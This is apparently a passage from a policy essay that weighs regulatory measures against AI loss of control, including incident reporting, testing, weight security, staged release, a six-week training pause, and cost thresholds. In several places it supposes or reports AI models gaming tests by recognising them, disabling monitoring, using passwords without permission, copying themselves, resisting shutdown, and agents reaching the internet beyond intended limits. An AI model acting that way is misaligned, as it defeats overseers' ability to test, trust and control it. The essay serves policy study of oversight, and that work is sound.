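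Precaution also has drawbacks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that drastic measures based on a fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Restricting who may build powerful models, for example, would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society dependent on a handful of systems with the same weaknesses. This argument resembles Sunstein's complaint about the precautionary principle and is a strong objection to licensing and long pauses.

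The risk of concentrating power or depriving people of a useful product is a much weaker objection to requiring incident reports. Reports take up staff time, and a badly drafted rule could send officials too many trivial ones, but neither problem has those effects. How much evidence officials should demand therefore depends on the measure they are considering.

### Five measures compared

The table assesses five proposals using the earlier questions about choosing measures. A model's "weights" are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a few users, then gradually widens access.

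| Measure | Does it help whichever side is right? | Can officials undo it? | Will it produce evidence about the disputed links? | Does it depend on the details of the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Yes, it also reveals misuse and ordinary faults | Yes | Yes, about behaviour in real use, if near misses count | Not much, unless the first serious incident is already beyond recovery |
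| Independent testing | Yes, it also finds abilities that criminals could exploit | Yes | Yes, but less if models recognise tests | Somewhat, because testers mostly find what they look for |
| Securing model weights | Yes, it also keeps out thieves | Yes, though the money is gone | Very little | Somewhat, because a model can do harm without copying itself |
| Staged release | Yes, it also exposes faults while few people use the model | Yes | Yes, from early users | Somewhat, because it does nothing about an escape before release |
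| Pause in training | Only if developers use the time well | Yes, though lost time is gone | Only if researchers run the relevant experiments | Heavily, because rivals must stop too and the danger must come from new models |

Incident reporting does best, but its value depends on how the law defines an incident. California and New York mostly require reports only after injury or serious damage. Experts dispute the earlier steps, so regulators would learn more from reports that a system had disabled its monitoring or used a password without permission, even if no harm followed. The EU's Code comes closer, since near misses can oblige a company to reassess its safety plan. Britain's surveillance unit in Edinburgh detected the human form of mad cow disease only after people had fallen ill, whereas with AI, officials could collect warnings before anyone is hurt. Uuk and colleagues caution that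 nobody may be able to detect the most severe incidents or recover from them, so reporting is necessary but not sufficient.

Independent testing can provide evidence about whether a model has unintended aims (the second link) and whether it acts against oversight (the third). Uuk and colleagues recommend testing what models do over asking them about themselves, because a model may answer questions about itself from memory. The Code generally requires outside evaluators as well as the company's own staff, and suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. That is enough time to repeat known experiments on a new model, but probably not to investigate a surprising result.

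Securing a powerful model's weights makes sense even to someone who thinks loss of control is a fantasy, because criminals and foreign governments have obvious reasons to steal them. The Code's benchmark for an outside attack is a team of about ten experienced professionals who start with no access to the company and spend several months and up to €1 million. A model that tried to copy itself would already be inside, so regulators who care about loss of control should pay most attention to the Code's separate requirement to protect against insiders.

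Staged release is another measure that companies often adopt for reasons besides preventing loss of control. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic was holding back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. The restriction also gives the company a chance to notice a model resisting oversight before many people depend on it.

Some useful precautions don't require anyone to decide whether models scheme. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the tools and permissions it needs for its task, as companies already do with employees' access to computers. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, borrow a method of hazard analysis from safety-critical industries. They look for ways the people and machines meant to control a system could fail to do so, even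 if every component works as intended. Both approaches depend on limits that hold in practice, and OpenAI's agents reached the internet even though the company had intended to keep them off it.

### A six-week pause

Pausing training is the most disputed of the five measures, and there is now a small example of it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued.

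The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the 42-day training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of its length. A low figure is plausible because Anthropic's researchers kept working on ideas for the next model and the announcement did not bind other developers.

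This estimate measures how long the delay postpones dangerous capabilities, not how much safer the model will be. If Anthropic's engineers use the six weeks to close a security gap they would otherwise have left open, the delay may be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time. If they find nothing to fix, the company will have lost six weeks for very little benefit. Anthropic could make the pause more useful to regulators by publishing what it tested and what it changed.

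The 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research accomplished more, because it covered specific experiments and ended with a plan for resuming them. If a pause in AI training ended on a fixed date without anything like NIH's later tests of whether the danger was real, experts would disagree just as much as before.

### A cheap measure and a costly one

The action threshold (net cost divided by the loss prevented) can be far higher for a costly measure than for a cheap one. As an example with invented figures, suppose a serious loss of control would cause $2 trillion of damage.

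A programme of incident reporting and independent testing costs $1 billion over five years and would prevent 5% of the damage, or $100 billion. Its threshold is $1 billion ÷ $100 billion, or 1%. If the programme also saves $900 million by catching ordinary faults and misuse, its net cost falls to $100 million and its threshold to 0.1%.

A one-year pause by every leading developer would cost $500 billion in delayed benefits and prevent half of the damage, or $1 trillion, so its threshold is 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50%. A pause by one developer alone would cost $50 billion but prevent only 1% of the damage, or $20 billion.

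| Measure | Net cost | Damage prevented | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and testing | $1 billion | $100 billion | 1% |
| Reporting and testing, with savings from other faults | $0.1 billion | $100 billion | 0.1% |
| Pause by all leading developers | $500 billion | $1 trillion | 50% |
| Pause by one developer | $50 billion | $20 billion | 250% |

A threshold above 100% means the measure isn't worth taking even for someone certain that the harm is coming. With these figures, people who are very worried about AI should oppose a pause by one company alone and work on getting the other companies to join.

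The table also shows why side benefits matter when experts are divided. A sceptic who puts the chance of a serious loss of control at 0.5% should reject the reporting programme if it has no other use, but accept it if it also catches fraud and faulty software. An expert who puts the chance at 20% should accept it either way. Both should reject even the pause by all developers.

That last result depends heavily on the $2 trillion damage figure. If the damage would instead be $200 trillion, nearly two years of world economic output, and each measure would prevent the same share of it, every threshold falls to a hundredth of what it was. The threshold is then 0.5% for a pause by all developers and 2.5% for a pause by one. The worried expert should now support both pauses, while the sceptic is undecided about the first and still rejects the second. Much of the argument over pausing is therefore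 about how bad the harm would be, which is the last link in the causal chain and the one with the least evidence. A regulator should be especially wary of letting an enormous imagined loss make up for the lack of a specific mechanism.

These calculations also assume that a pause prevents damage instead of postponing it. A pause prevents damage only if someone uses the time to make AI systems easier to control. Otherwise, the damage happens a year later and the benefits are much smaller than those in the table.

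### Where the comparison with chemicals and biosafety breaks down

Unlike a rat in a feeding study, an AI model may behave differently because it is being studied. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model tends to resist oversight, and has a test as accurate as the experiment described earlier. A clean result would lower the probability to about 9%. But if a model with the tendency recognises the test half the time and behaves well whenever it does, the test detects the tendency only 40% of the time instead of 80%, and a clean result lowers the probability only to about 22%. A regulator who didn't know how often models recognised tests couldn't tell which figure was right.

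The Code requires developers to use methods that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its testers, and to give testers suitable access, which can include the model's written reasoning. These measures may help, but they may not be enough. It would be wiser to give clean test results less weight than a clean toxicology study, and to rely more on records of what models do in ordinary use.

AI developers also control much more of the evidence than chemical companies do. Monsanto kept many of its glyphosate studies unpublished, but any laboratory could buy glyphosate and study it. Outsiders can experiment on an AI model that its developer has released, but they lack the training data.

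The new laws give outsiders only partial access to this evidence. Under the Code, companies must give the AI Office at least five random examples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if it asks. They normally cannot delay publication of an outside evaluator's findings by more than 30 working days. California lets companies remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish. It also exempts incident reports from its public records law and releases only an anonymised summary each year. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat it. But experts can't revise their probabilities using reports they aren't allowed to read. A state could solve much of this problem by giving confidential access to a panel of outside experts, including sceptics.

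AI models also change quickly. Saccharin was the same molecule in 2000 as in 1977, so evidence about it accumulated over two decades of research. The models in Uuk and colleagues' review were already a generation old when it appeared. A finding that one model does not resist shutdown is only weak evidence about its successor, especially if the developer has changed the training method.

Toxicologists sometimes judge a new chemical by a similar one they have already tested, and the Code has a similar shortcut. A company can skip outside testing if a new model scores no higher than an accepted one on quick benchmarks and the company knows of no difference that would materially raise the risk. This saves a lot of needless work, but a change in training could alter what a model tends to do without raising its scores, and the company might not know that the model's behavior had changed.

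The legal definitions can become outdated too. The American state laws identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them, so they can miss a very capable model that was trained efficiently. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition, but that review concerns which companies the law covers, not whether the mechanism is real. Annual reviews are also slow for a technology that can change substantially in a few months. The Code is better here because a serious incident or a material change in a model's capabilities or propensities can require a company to reassess its safety plan before the yearly review is due.

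Finally, if one country stops training advanced models, its rivals may not. An EU ban on bisphenol A in food cans means EU citizens consume less of it whatever other countries do, but a country that stops training advanced models does not protect itself from an AI system that escapes control elsewhere. In this respect AI is more like mirror bacteria. However, few scientists want to make mirror bacteria and no company earns billions of dollars from them, whereas AI developers compete for customers and investors, and their governments compete for military and economic advantage.

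Competition is a strong argument against one company or country making a pause that would set it back, particularly if a less careful rival would take the lead, but a poor argument against reporting, testing and security, which slow a developer down very little. Illinois and New York both copied much of California's law within about a year, and large developers can satisfy many of the three states' requirements with the same documents. An agreement among rival governments to stop training would be far harder to reach, because each would need to check that the others were keeping to it.
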